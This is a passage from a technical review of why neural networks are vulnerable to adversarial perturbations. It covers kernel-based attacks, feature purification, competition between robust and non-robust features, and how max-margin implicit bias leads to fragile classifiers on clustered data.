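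$$x'=x-\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x f_t(x)\big).$$

To compute this, an attacker needs the architecture, the training data and the image's label, but not the network's weights. The attacker does not need to train a substitute network either.

For the networks in their experiment, which have one trained hidden layer of ReLU units, the kernel is

$$\Theta(x,x')=\Big(\frac12-\frac{\theta}{2\pi}\Big)\,x\cdot x',$$

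where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. The factor in brackets is the probability that a random ReLU unit is active for both. In the infinite-width limit the random weights average out, so nothing random is left in the formula.

Tsilivis and Kempe trained networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units on MNIST and on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes, using three random starts for each dataset. Throughout training, the networks' loss gradients were closely aligned with the kernel's. On the car and plane images, attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Attacks computed from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks themselves, and both eventually reduced it to 0%.

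This fills two gaps in the argument from random weights, which did not cover networks without their initial function and could not explain why attacks transfer between networks. Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted the initial function from the networks' outputs and still found them completely vulnerable. They also found that the gradients of networks with different random starts all clustered around the kernel's gradient, so an attack on one should fool the others. That explains transfer within one architecture. They suggest that the explanation might extend to networks of different depths, whose kernels have related formulas, but they did not test this.

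### One function for each eigenvector

The predictor is a sum of functions $f^{(i)}$, one for each eigenvector $v_i$ of the kernel matrix on the training data. An eigenvector assigns a number to every training image. The function $f^{(i)}$ extends this pattern to new images, with a weight that depends on how well the pattern matches the labels. Substituting the eigenvectors into the closed-form solution gives

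$$f_t(x)=\sum_i\big(1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\big)\,f^{(i)}(x),$$

so a function whose eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is 100 times larger reaches any given fraction of its full strength 100 times sooner. The gradient splits in the same way, which shows how much each function contributes to an adversarial perturbation.

Tsilivis and Kempe computed these functions for infinitely wide fully connected networks of several depths and for two convolutional ones. They treated each function as a separate classifier and measured its accuracy on held-out images, first without an attack and then under a one-step attack aimed at that function alone.

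The functions with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some were easy to interpret. On a picture of a car, the fourth seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. The leading functions were also fairly similar across architectures. But many of the first 100 functions were useful but non-robust, and their gradients looked like noise to a person.

The factor $1/\lambda_i$ in the definition of $f^{(i)}$ may explain why features become less robust as the eigenvalue shrinks. When an eigenvalue is small, the eigenvector often assigns opposite values to similar images. The contributions of these images to the prediction nearly cancel, and dividing by $\lambda_i$ magnifies the small remainder, so a slight change to the input can have a large effect. Tsilivis and Kempe make the related point that the functions fitted first vary slowly across inputs, and they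 associate these functions with robust features.

The order of fitting also helps explain why accuracy and robustness can move in opposite directions during training. The network first fits mostly robust functions, then adds fragile ones that improve its accuracy on clean images but give an attacker more to exploit.

### Why keeping only the robust features fails

If the fragile functions cause the vulnerability, removing them should reduce it. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the functions by their accuracy under attack and built new kernel machines from only the most robust ones, varying how many they kept. On cars versus planes, this gave some robustness and worked best with an intermediate number of functions. On MNIST with all ten digits, they could not get reasonable accuracy without giving up robustness.

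A sum of robust functions need not be robust. Suppose one function contributes 1.0 to a prediction and another contributes $-0.9$. The total is only 0.1, so a perturbation too small to change the sign of either function can change the sign of their sum.

In the filtering experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, robust features were enough for a fairly robust classifier, but those features came from an adversarially trained network. Tsilivis and Kempe had to select from the features of a kernel fixed in advance. Their result is compatible with the filtering experiment if adversarial training creates robust features that the fixed kernel lacks, and they did find that the tangent kernel changes substantially during adversarial training.

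### What this implies about feature learning

A fixed kernel can still depend on useful, non-robust features, so the view of Ilyas and colleagues does not by itself imply that feature learning causes adversarial vulnerability. The usual wording makes this easy to miss. For example, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines a useful feature as one "learned by" the classifier.

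*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) also argues that features in the lazy regime may not be found in hidden units. It proposes a broader definition, under which features reflect correlations between data points and evolve during training. By this definition, even a lazy network learns features, although its kernel does not change.

The relabelling experiment does not require feature learning either. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, analysed it for lazy networks and any data distribution. In the simplest case, with $N$ training examples and training time $T$, the adversarial perturbation of an input $x$ points along

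$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x,x_k)\,x_k+\xi.$$

For ReLU networks, $\Phi$ is the probability that a random unit is active for both inputs. The sum combines the training images, each with the sign of its label, and can grow with training time and dimension, while the remainder $\xi$ stays bounded up to logarithmic factors. A single perturbation can therefore contain information about the whole training set, even though it looks like noise.

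Kumano and colleagues then prove that a second network, trained only on mislabelled adversarial examples, makes the same predictions as the first if the main terms of both networks' outputs are large enough and have the same sign. Requiring the same sign assumes part of the conclusion, so the theorem is less general than "any data distribution" suggests. An earlier proof covered feature-learning networks under stricter assumptions about the data. Success in the relabelling experiment therefore does not show whether a network is in the kernel or the feature-learning regime.

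A dataset can contain non-robust features, but the model and its training determine how much the predictions depend on them. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* found that kernel machines were up to 40 percentage points more accurate under attack than cleanly trained neural networks on the same multiclass tasks, and up to 70 points more accurate on binary ones. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate, fragile one. Feature learning could still increase or reduce a model's dependence on non-robust features.

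### Beyond small tasks and lazy networks

The evidence from fixed kernels comes from small problems, partly because computing the kernel's derivatives takes a lot of computation. Tsilivis and Kempe also tested transfer only from kernels to wide networks trained in the lazy regime, so their attack may not work on the networks people normally use. In lecture notes a year later, Cagnetta and colleagues, including Tsilivis and Kempe, still called the kernel regime's relevance to practical networks an open question.

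*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) trained small networks, with layers of 100 units, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. It computed each trained network's tangent kernel and used it in a support vector machine, a standard kernel classifier. The resulting classifiers were much more vulnerable than the networks themselves, so even a kernel taken from a trained network can be a poor guide to that network's robustness.

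Eigenvectors may still be informative about networks that have learned features. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) computed them from the tangent kernels of trained models. In small networks that do modular arithmetic, the leading eigenvectors matched the features the networks were known to use. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, they recovered grammatical features better than a standard analysis of the model's activations. No one has yet tested whether changing the model along these directions would change its behaviour.

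## Feature purification: how training adds dense mixtures to learned features

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) analyse a task on which feature learning seems both to reduce and to increase a network's dependence on non-robust features. In clean training, many hidden units learn almost exactly the feature that a robust classifier needs, but their weight vectors also gain a small component along all the other features at once. Allen-Zhu and Li call this component a dense mixture and prove that an attacker can exploit it. Adversarial training then removes most of its effect while changing the weights very little, which they call feature purification.

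### Inputs made of a few active features

The inputs follow a sparse coding model, which researchers have long used for images, text and speech. Each input combines a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$x=Mz+\xi.$$

The patterns are the columns $M_1,\dots,M_d$ of the matrix $M$, and they are features in the sense of directions in the data. They have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The vector $z$ gives the strength of each pattern, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are non-zero, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The non-zero entries have sizes between $1/\sqrt k$ and 1 and are equally likely to be positive or negative, so $Mz$ typically has length about 1.

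The label is $y=\mathrm{sign}(w^*\cdot z)$, the sign of a weighted sum of the features present, where every entry of $w^*$ is of order 1 in size. The features are perpendicular, so any mixing of them in the weights must come from training rather than from overlap in the data.

### Why ignoring small signals makes a classifier robust

Without noise, a linear classifier with weight vector $Mw^*$ computes $w^*\cdot z$ exactly and never makes a mistake on clean inputs. Its output usually has magnitude about 1, but its weight vector has length about $\sqrt d$, so the decision boundary is only about $1/\sqrt d$ away. Allen-Zhu and Li note that no linear classifier can withstand perturbations of this size. The attack slightly shifts all $d$ features, nearly all of which are absent from the input.

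A robust classifier can ignore the absent features by counting a feature only when its signal is large enough:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d} w^*_j\,(M_j\cdot x)\;\mathbf 1\Big[|M_j\cdot x|\ge \tfrac{1}{2\sqrt k}\Big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A perturbation much shorter than $1/\sqrt k$ cannot push an absent feature over this threshold, so it can change the output only through the $k$ features that are present, and by at most about $\sqrt k$ times its length. Changing the sign of an output of size 1 therefore takes a perturbation of length about $1/\sqrt k$, and no classifier can increase this length by more than a constant factor.

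ReLU units can approximate this threshold, since a unit with a negative bias outputs zero until its input is large enough. A network with one hidden layer can therefore represent a robust classifier for this task, though training may not find it.

### How hidden units come to specialise

The network has $m$ pairs of ReLU units, where $m$ is slightly larger than $d$:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-w_i\cdot x-b)\big].$$

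Each pair behaves like a single unit that responds only when $|w_i\cdot x| > b$, so we call it a unit. Allen-Zhu and Li also add a little random noise to each unit's input, which smooths the function and simplifies the proof. Gradient descent trains the hidden weights on the logistic loss with weight decay, starting from very small random values. The output weights stay fixed at 1.

At the start, every weight vector has a small random component along each of the $d$ features. With more than $d$ units, there is at least one for each feature $M_j$ whose component along $M_j$ is slightly larger than its components along all the others. The bias $b$ starts at a level where a strong $M_j$ in the input is enough to activate that unit, while the other features seldom do so on their own. When $M_j$ is present, its sign helps predict the label, so the gradient steadily increases the unit's weight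 along $M_j$. The bias rises at the same time, which keeps the unit's other components from growing as large.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare this process to a lottery whose winners are determined by the starting weights. The lottery ends while the network's accuracy is still around 50%, and each winning unit keeps its feature for the rest of training. The process takes the network far outside the lazy regime. By the end, the weight vectors are almost uncorrelated with their starting values, and the units respond to different inputs than they did at first.

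### How each gradient step adds to the mixture

Once a unit has specialised, gradient descent moves its weights approximately along the average of $y\,\ell'\,Mz$ over the inputs that activate it. The factor $\ell'$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for inputs that the network fits badly. To see how far a step goes in the direction $Mw^*=\sum_j w_j^*M_j$, take the inner product of the two:

$$\mathbb E\big[\,y\,\ell'\,\mathbf 1[\text{unit active}]\;w^*\cdot z\,\big]=\mathbb E\big[\,\ell'\,\mathbf 1[\text{unit active}]\;|w^*\cdot z|\,\big].$$

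The two sides are equal because $y$ is the sign of $w^*\cdot z$. The right side is never negative, so every step pushes the unit slightly along $Mw^*$, a direction that contains all $d$ features. This would happen even if the unit had started as exactly $M_j$, so the mixture does not come from the random starting weights.

The proof also shows what limits its size. A specialised unit is active on about $k/d$ of the inputs, so with learning rate $\eta$ each step adds about $\eta k/d$ to the inner product of $w_i$ with $Mw^*$. Weight decay removes a fraction of about $\eta/d$ per step. The two effects balance when the inner product reaches about $k$. Since $Mw^*$ has a squared length of about $d$, this corresponds to a weight of about $k/d$ on each feature. Up to constants and slowly growing factors, the unit ends up as

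$$w_i\approx M_j+\frac kd\sum_{j'\ne j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'}.$$

The first term is the pure feature and the sum is the dense mixture.

Training on clean data does not push gradient descent to remove the mixture. On a clean input, the mixture contributes about $\frac kd|w^*\cdot z|$ to the unit's input, which is of order $k/d$ and far below the threshold of about $1/\sqrt k$. A perturbation of length $\tau$ along $Mw^*$ contributes about $k\tau/\sqrt d$. Per unit of length, this is $\sqrt d$ times the contribution of a clean input. The training data contains no inputs that point in this direction, so the weakness does not affect the clean loss.

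The mixture also builds up when noise is strong. When the noise is larger than the signal, a linear classifier based on $Mw^*$ cannot classify even clean inputs well. But the direction still correlates with the label among the inputs that activate a unit, and gradient descent follows that correlation even if the direction would make a poor classifier. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore attribute the mixture to gradient descent, since other weights would fit the data just as well without it.

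### What the theorems prove

The main results take $k=d^{0.36}$ and describe what happens as $d$ grows. Theorem 5.1 concerns clean training. After about $d^{1.01}/\eta$ steps, the network classifies nearly all clean inputs correctly, but its robust error approaches 1 at a radius slightly below $1/\sqrt k$. The attack is

$$\delta=-\tau\,y\,\frac{Mw^*}{\|Mw^*\|_2}.$$

Overfitting cannot explain the vulnerability, because the labels contain no noise and the result still holds with unlimited training data and after more than polynomially many steps.

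Theorem 5.2 shows that each weight vector has a bounded number of large components, and that the random initialization alone determines which features these lie along. The components along all other features are at most slightly larger than $k/d$, and their average differs from $k/d$ by at most a factor of a very small power of $d$. A number of units proportional to $d$ have exactly one large component, which gives the form above.

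Theorem 5.3 covers adversarial training that starts from the cleanly trained network. After about $k^2/\eta$ further steps, the robust error approaches 0 against all perturbations within a radius slightly below $1/\sqrt k$, although the attack used in training takes only one gradient step. The proof shows that the network is almost linear over such short distances, so one step finds nearly the worst perturbation. The total squared change in the weights during adversarial training is a vanishing fraction of their total squared length.

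The theorem's proof compares the network with a copy whose mixtures have been deleted, and shows that adversarial training reaches a loss about as low as the copy's. The mixtures must therefore lose their effect on the output, but traces of them may remain in the weights. The theorem does not cover adversarial training from random weights, which is the usual practice, though Allen-Zhu and Li expect that such training avoids learning the mixtures in the first place.

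### How large the gap is

This example illustrates what these results might mean at a realistic size, with $d=10^6$, $k=d^{0.36}\approx145$, no noise, and all the constants in the theory set to 1.

| Classifier | Radius at which it fails | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $1/\sqrt d$ | 0.001 |
| Network after clean training | $\sqrt d/k^2$ | 0.048 |
| Network after purification | $1/\sqrt k$ | 0.083 |

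The middle value is a rough estimate that does not appear in the paper. A perturbation of length $\tau$ along $Mw^*$ shifts the input of each specialised unit by about $k\tau/\sqrt d$ through its dense mixture. About $k$ units are active on a given image, and their shifts all push the output the same way, so the output changes by about $k^2\tau/\sqrt d$. Setting this equal to 1, the typical size of the output, gives $\tau\approx\sqrt d/k^2$. At this radius, each unit's input moves by only 0.007, well below the threshold of about 0.08. The attack therefore switches almost no units on or off, and changes the output through the combined effect of 145 small shifts.

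Under this attack, the pure part of each weight vector shifts a unit's input by only $\tau/\sqrt d$, or about 0.00005, which is 1/145 of the shift the mixture causes. The mixture makes up only about 2% of the weight vector's squared length, so adversarial training can remove it and improve robustness while leaving the weights nearly the same.

The estimate agrees with Appendix E of the paper, which proves that the attack succeeds at a radius of $\sqrt d/k^2$ times a very small power of $d$ but does not prove that shorter perturbations fail. By the same rough arithmetic, an attack along the network's full gradient, which also uses the pure features, would need a length of about 0.041. That is a bit shorter, but still about 40 times the length needed to fool the linear classifier.

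In this example, learning features makes the network nearly 50 times as robust as a linear classifier, and the dense mixtures reduce its robustness by less than a factor of two. This reduction also grows slowly with dimension. At $k=d^{0.36}$, the ratio between the last two rows of the table is $d^{0.04}$, so $d$ would have to reach $10^{25}$ before the mixtures reduced robustness by a factor of ten.

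The result also depends on how sparse the data is. The proof that adversarial training beats clean training covers $k$ between about $d^{0.3334}$ and $d^{0.3999}$, or roughly 100 to 250 active features in a million dimensions. Below 100, the estimated perturbation size for the mixture attack exceeds $1/\sqrt k$, so the mixtures are no longer the main weakness. At 250, the clean-trained network fails at a perturbation size of about 0.016, and the purified network at 0.063, about four times as large.

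### Fixed features on the same data

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a network with fixed random features would do even worse. Their Theorem 5.6 covers functions of the network's neural tangent kernel, with any number of units up to a fixed power of $d$. When $k$ is a small enough power of $d$, every such function has a robust error of at least about one half against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $1/k^{100}$. No training method, including adversarial training, can avoid this error. In contrast, an adversarially trained network with learned features withstands perturbations of size about $1/k^{1.76}$.

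The same paper therefore attributes one weakness to learned features and a worse one to fixed features. Intuitively, a random unit responds to a blend of all the features, so it cannot filter out a particular feature's signal when that feature is absent. The proof approximates the kernel function by a low-degree polynomial and finds a perturbation $\delta$ whose effect outweighs that of the input. The function then gives the same answer for $z+\delta$ and $-z+\delta$, and one of these answers must be wrong because $z$ and $-z$ have opposite labels.

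The theorem is asymptotic. If the number of units is at most $d^C$, with $C>1$, the proof requires a radius $\tau$ with $\tau^{100000(C+1)}\ge 1/d$. For $d=10^6$, $\tau$ must exceed 0.9999. The largest entries of $z$ are 1, so the theorem does not apply to the numerical example. The two halves of the comparison also apply to different data. Fixed features are provably worse than purified ones only when $k$ is a very small power of $d$, but the appendix proves that clean training is fragile only when $k$ is above roughly $d^{1/3}$.

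The definition of the kernel also appears to contain a sign error. The network satisfies $f(-x)=-f(x)$, so its kernel functions should do the same. The printed definition subtracts two terms that the network's gradient adds, so every kernel function instead satisfies $p(-x)=p(x)$. Such a function misclassifies half of all inputs even without an attack, because $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely and have opposite labels. The proof uses the same sign, so it does not establish the result for the network's actual kernel.

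The claim may still be true. When all the biases are zero, the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)=u$ makes the correct kernel functions linear in $x$, and linear classifiers fail at $1/\sqrt d$. The argument needs to be corrected for other biases.

### One direction fools both kinds of model

The attack on the trained network uses $Mw^*$, the linear classifier's weight vector. Without noise, this direction is a useful, non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define it, because it predicts the label perfectly but a tiny perturbation reverses its prediction. The linear classifier relies entirely on this feature, while the trained network relies mainly on separate features with a threshold and keeps a small remnant of the linear solution in each unit.

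This makes it hard to say that feature learning causes the vulnerability here. The fragile direction comes from the data, and gradient descent would also push a linear model towards it. Feature learning greatly reduces the network's dependence on this direction but does not eliminate it. The theory does show that, even without label noise or a large initial function, a network can learn good features and still be much less robust than the best network of the same form.

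The shared direction also explains why attacks transfer between independently trained networks. The direction depends on the data and the labels, not on the networks' random starting weights.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Allen-Zhu and Li call the build-up of dense mixtures "one of the causes" of adversarial examples, and they trace it to the combination of gradient descent and sparse data. As a counterexample, they give data drawn from a well-behaved mixture of Gaussian distributions with labels from a linear classifier, on which clean training directly reaches the best possible robust accuracy. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) extends the theory to networks that learn features on one task for use in another, and it also treats sparsity as a key assumption. If all features were always active, each would contribute to the adversarial loss,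 and separating them in the hidden units would bring no benefit.

The biases are a less natural part of the set-up. Allen-Zhu and Li set them by a schedule instead of training them by gradient descent. The biases rise by a fixed amount at each step until they are slightly below $1/\sqrt{k}$, then stay there. Allen-Zhu and Li defend this schedule by pointing out that units in a wide ResNet also become active on fewer inputs as clean training proceeds. They add that their analysis extends to trained biases when the noise is large, but they omit the proof because it would be much more complicated.

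The schedule makes the negative result more striking, because clean training still adds mixtures to the weights even though the biases already suit a robust classifier. But the schedule also helps the units specialise, so the theorem does not show that ordinary training would find such clean features to begin with.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and with deeper ResNets. Clean training gave ResNet-34 an accuracy of 93.9% on ordinary images and 0.0% under each of four attacks. They then compared adversarial training from random weights with adversarial training from the cleanly trained weights:

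| Attack | From random weights: robust (clean) accuracy | From cleanly trained weights: robust (clean) accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 61.4% (82.3%) | 61.9% (83.9%) |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 45.7% (71.6%) | 46.0% (73.7%) |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 59.8% (78.3%) | 60.0% (79.2%) |
| $\ell_2$, 1 | 42.3% (64.3%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

Starting from clean features did no harm. This may be because those features already contain most of what a robust network needs, though it could also be because adversarial training overwrote them.

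A further experiment measured how much the weights changed, starting from an adversarially trained ResNet-34. For a chosen layer, the researchers froze the earlier layers and gave that layer and all later ones new random weights. They trained these layers first on clean images and then adversarially. After the clean training, robust accuracy was 0%, even though the frozen layers came from a robust network. So robust early features alone do not protect a network whose later layers have had only clean training.

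The researchers compared weight vectors using the absolute cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Feature purification predicts a value below about 0.2 between the random and the cleanly trained weights, and above about 0.8 between the cleanly and the adversarially trained weights. The researchers report that AlexNet and ResNet-34 follow this pattern. In the ResNet-34 comparison, the second round of training raised robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%.

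The similarity is high partly because the last stage ended once the network matched the accuracy of the original robust network. It was stopped there because, with weight decay, the units can otherwise drift a long way and even swap places. The experiment therefore shows that a small change to the weights can be enough for robustness, but not that adversarial training always makes only a small change.

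They also checked whether features and perturbations are sparse or dense. With the first-layer features of an adversarially trained AlexNet, they could reconstruct images using on average no more than 4.05% of the available features. They needed more with features from clean training. They then reconstructed adversarial perturbations from the robust features, which took more features for perturbations against cleanly trained networks than for those against robust networks. The theory predicts this difference if an attacker exploits the dense mixtures first.

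Purification may also explain why Goodfellow and colleagues found the weights of an adversarially trained network easier to interpret. If a dense mixture looks like noise to a person, removing it should leave a recognisable pattern. When Allen-Zhu and Li adjusted an image to activate a single deep unit as strongly as possible, the result was often recognisable for a robust network but not for a cleanly trained one.

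This evidence fits the theory but does not isolate the mechanism. Nobody knows the true dictionary $M$ for photographs, so the experiments could not measure how much of $Mw^*$ each unit contains. A more direct test would be to subtract an estimated mixture from a cleanly trained network and see whether its robustness improves, but the experiments did not include this.

Some later work assumes that training produces dense mixtures. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, use them to explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. They argue that a newly learned feature comes with a mixture that training has not yet purified, so learning the feature can at first increase the adversarial loss, and the network may never learn it. But they take $k$ to be the number of image classes instead of the number of active features, so their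 estimate of the mixture's size does not follow from the original theorem.

### When the data itself contains fragile features

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2025), also co-written by Yuanzhi Li, gives a different account of how feature learning goes wrong. In its theory, non-robust features are separate patterns in the data, and clean training learns them in preference to robust ones.

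Each input consists of many patches, like small regions of an image. Each class $y$ has a robust feature $u_y$ and a non-robust feature $v_y$. In an input from class $y$, a few patches contain $u_y$, such as a cat's ears, at a high strength $\alpha$. Most patches contain $v_y$, such as faint background texture, at a low strength $\beta$ comparable to the noise. An attacker can change each patch enough to replace $v_y$ with another class's non-robust feature, but not enough to hide $u_y$.

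A network that uses only robust features and a network that uses only non-robust ones can both fit the clean data almost perfectly, so the clean loss does not favour either. The outcome depends on which features grow faster. Li and Li study a convolutional network with one hidden layer and a smoothed ReLU that is cubic near zero. If $A$ and $B$ are a unit's weights on the robust and non-robust features of its class, then early in training each step increases them by about

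$$\Delta A\propto \eta A^2\sum_{\text{robust patches}}\alpha^3,\qquad \Delta B\propto \eta B^2\sum_{\text{other patches}}\beta^3.$$

Because each growth rate depends on the square of the current weight, a small lead quickly becomes a large one. Li and Li assume that the weak patches are so numerous that their sum is much larger than the robust signal, so the non-robust features grow faster. Once these features fit the training data, the loss is small and the robust features stop growing. The network then classifies almost all clean inputs correctly, but a perturbation that swaps the non-robust features makes it misclassify almost every time. The perturbation does not depend on the network's weights, so the theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

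Adversarial training starts the same way. But as the network comes to rely on the non-robust features, the attack becomes strong enough to cancel them in the training inputs, and their weights stop growing. The attack can only slightly weaken the robust features, so their weights keep growing until these features dominate. The resulting network is robust to every perturbation within the budget.

In a simulation with 16 patches, one contained a robust feature of strength 2 and the other 15 each contained a non-robust feature of strength 1. The cubed strengths add up to 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, and clean training favoured the non-robust one, as expected. Under adversarial training with an attack budget of 1.2, the network also learned mostly the non-robust features at first, with perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Around epoch 150, it began to learn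 the robust features more strongly, and robust accuracy began to rise.

This is a clearer case of harmful feature learning than dense mixtures are, because the competition that shuts out the robust features happens only when hidden weights grow. However, the result depends on the assumption that the few strong patches have the smaller sum. If they had the larger sum, the network would learn the robust features under the same equations, and clean training would make it robust.

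The two theories also disagree about adversarial training. Under feature purification, it only removes the dense mixtures from features that clean training has found, without learning new robust features or removing existing non-robust ones. In Li and Li's theory, adversarial training makes robust features that clean training barely learned dominate the network, which requires a much larger change in the weights.

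Li and Li also ran experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Using the reconstruction method of Ilyas and colleagues, they made one version of each dataset from the features of a cleanly trained network and another from those of an adversarially trained network. They then tracked new networks' accuracy on both versions during training. Clean training improved accuracy mainly on the first version, and adversarial training improved it more on the second. This agrees with the theory, but the test is somewhat circular. The first version preserves whatever a cleanly trained network responds to, so another cleanly trained network should do well on it under almost any theory.

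## How gradient descent merges features that a robust network keeps apart

In Li and Li's theory, clean training leads a network to rely on fragile patterns over robust ones. But even when every pattern is robust, a network can become fragile if training merges the patterns into an average. Several papers since 2022 have studied this on clustered data. The most detailed results assume correct labels and tiny starting weights, so neither label noise nor a large initial function can explain the fragility.

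### Clusters and a robust way to classify them

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023), each input comes from one of $K$ clusters. The cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ all have the same length and are nearly perpendicular to each other. Every input in a cluster has the same label, but each class contains many clusters. For example, one class could contain cats, cars and ships, and the other dogs, planes and trucks. The papers scale the centres differently, so the distances below are fractions of a centre's length unless stated otherwise.

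Perpendicular centres of length 1 are $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart, which is far enough for a robust classifier to exist. Frei and colleagues build such a classifier with one ReLU unit per cluster. The unit for the cluster centred at $\mu_k$ receives $4\mu_k\cdot x-2$, which is about 2 for inputs from that cluster and about $-2$ for other inputs, so exactly one unit is active on a typical input. A small perturbation can slightly reduce that unit's output but cannot activate the others. Frei and colleagues prove that the network withstands every perturbation up to one eighth of a centre's length.

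A linear classifier with weight vector $\sum_k y_k\mu_k$ also labels nearly all clean inputs correctly. Its output is typically about 1 in size, but its weight vector has length $\sqrt K$, so a perturbation of size about $1/\sqrt K$ can change its label. It is sensitive to all $K$ cluster directions, while the robust network is sensitive to only one near any given input. Both classifiers fit the data, so whether training produces a robust network depends on which kind of solution gradient descent finds.

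### The max-margin bias

Once a network classifies every training input correctly, making its outputs larger always lowers the logistic loss further, so gradient descent keeps increasing the size of the weights. In a two-layer ReLU network, doubling every weight and bias multiplies the output by four without changing any prediction. Robustness therefore depends only on the direction of $\theta$, the vector of all weights and biases.

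Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) identified where this direction ends up. If gradient flow reaches a low enough training loss, the direction converges to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i;\theta)\ge1\ \text{ for every training input } i.$$

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution but need not be the best solution. The max-margin bias means, roughly, that training favours networks that reach a given output with small weights.

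For a linear classifier without a bias term, small weights are good for robustness, because the distance to the boundary is the output divided by the length of the weight vector. A network with hidden units can have small weights without being robust. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with $d$ perpendicular training inputs, half in each class, and a network with one hidden unit per input. If each unit has a bias of $-1$, it stays off for every input but its own, and flipping a prediction takes a perturbation of half the input's length. Halving the hidden weights and removing the biases gives the same outputs on the training data with smaller weights, so this version is better by the max-margin criterion. But each unit is now exactly at its switching point for every input but its own. A perturbation can therefore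 slightly activate all the units of the opposite class, and one that is $2\sqrt2/\sqrt d$ of the input's length is enough to flip the prediction. For $d=10{,}000$, this is 2.8%, compared with 50% for the network with biases.

### Every max-margin solution is fragile on this data

At a KKT point, the weight vector of hidden unit $j$ has the form

$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\phi'_{ij}\,x_i.$$

Here $v_j$ is the unit's output weight, and $\phi'_{ij}$ is 1 if input $i$ activates the unit and 0 if it does not. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is never negative, and is zero unless input $i$ meets its constraint exactly, that is, lies on the margin. Each unit's weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of the training inputs that activate the unit.

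Vardi and colleagues used this to prove that every KKT point is fragile when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. Subtracting a small multiple of $\sum_i y_ix_i$ from a positive input never raises the pre-activation of a unit with a positive output weight, and it raises the pre-activation of every unit with a negative output weight. With $n$ training inputs, a perturbation of order $1/\sqrt n$ of an input's length flips the prediction. The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as training reaches a low loss.

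The result covers only the training inputs, and there must be fewer of them than dimensions. Experiments suggest this limit on their number is not essential. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random inputs, with $d$ between 100 and 1,000, until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$. At least 92% of the inputs ended up on or close to the margin, and one small perturbation, with its sign matched to the label, flipped the network's classification of all of these. Widths from 100 to 8,000 gave almost the same result. However, the labels were random, so these networks were memorising noise.

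Frei and colleagues removed both restrictions for clustered data with correct labels. Their theorem requires an average of at least $\ln^2 d$ training inputs per cluster, which is about 48 for $d=1{,}000$, and each class must have a fixed share of the clusters. With high probability, every KKT point then classifies nearly all new clean inputs correctly but misclassifies them after a perturbation of size of order $1/\sqrt K$. The perturbation is parallel to $\sum_k y_k\mu_k$, the weight vector of the linear classifier. This direction depends only on the data, so the same perturbation, up to its sign, works on nearly all inputs and on every network that training could converge to.

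The theorems for random and lazy networks gave a radius of about $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. Here the radius depends on the number of clusters, $K$, so it would not shrink if $d$ grew with $K$ fixed. The result also belongs to the feature-learning regime, as Frei and colleagues emphasise, because weights that grow without limit must eventually move far from their starting values, even if training begins in the lazy regime.

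### How long the limit takes

These theorems describe what happens after infinitely long training, and convergence can be extremely slow. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study perhaps the simplest case, with two ReLU units and two training points at $-1$ and $1$. The max-margin solution has its boundary at 0 and is the most robust one. Gradient descent converges to it, but for almost all starting weights that already classify both points correctly, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only as $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps.

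The boundary is at $(b_2-b_1)/(w_1-w_2)$, where $w_1,w_2$ are the units' weights and $b_1,b_2$ their biases. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like $\ln t$. In about 10% of the runs that fitted the data, the numerator settled at 1 or more. In those runs, the boundary comes within 0.01 of its best position only when the denominator reaches about 100, which by a rough estimate takes $10^{43}$ steps.

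By the same rough arithmetic, after a million steps the boundary in a typical run is only about 0.03 from its best position, so the network is already nearly as robust as it can be. But the result shows why a theorem about the limit, whether that limit is robust or fragile, may be a poor guide to an actual trained network.

### Feature averaging

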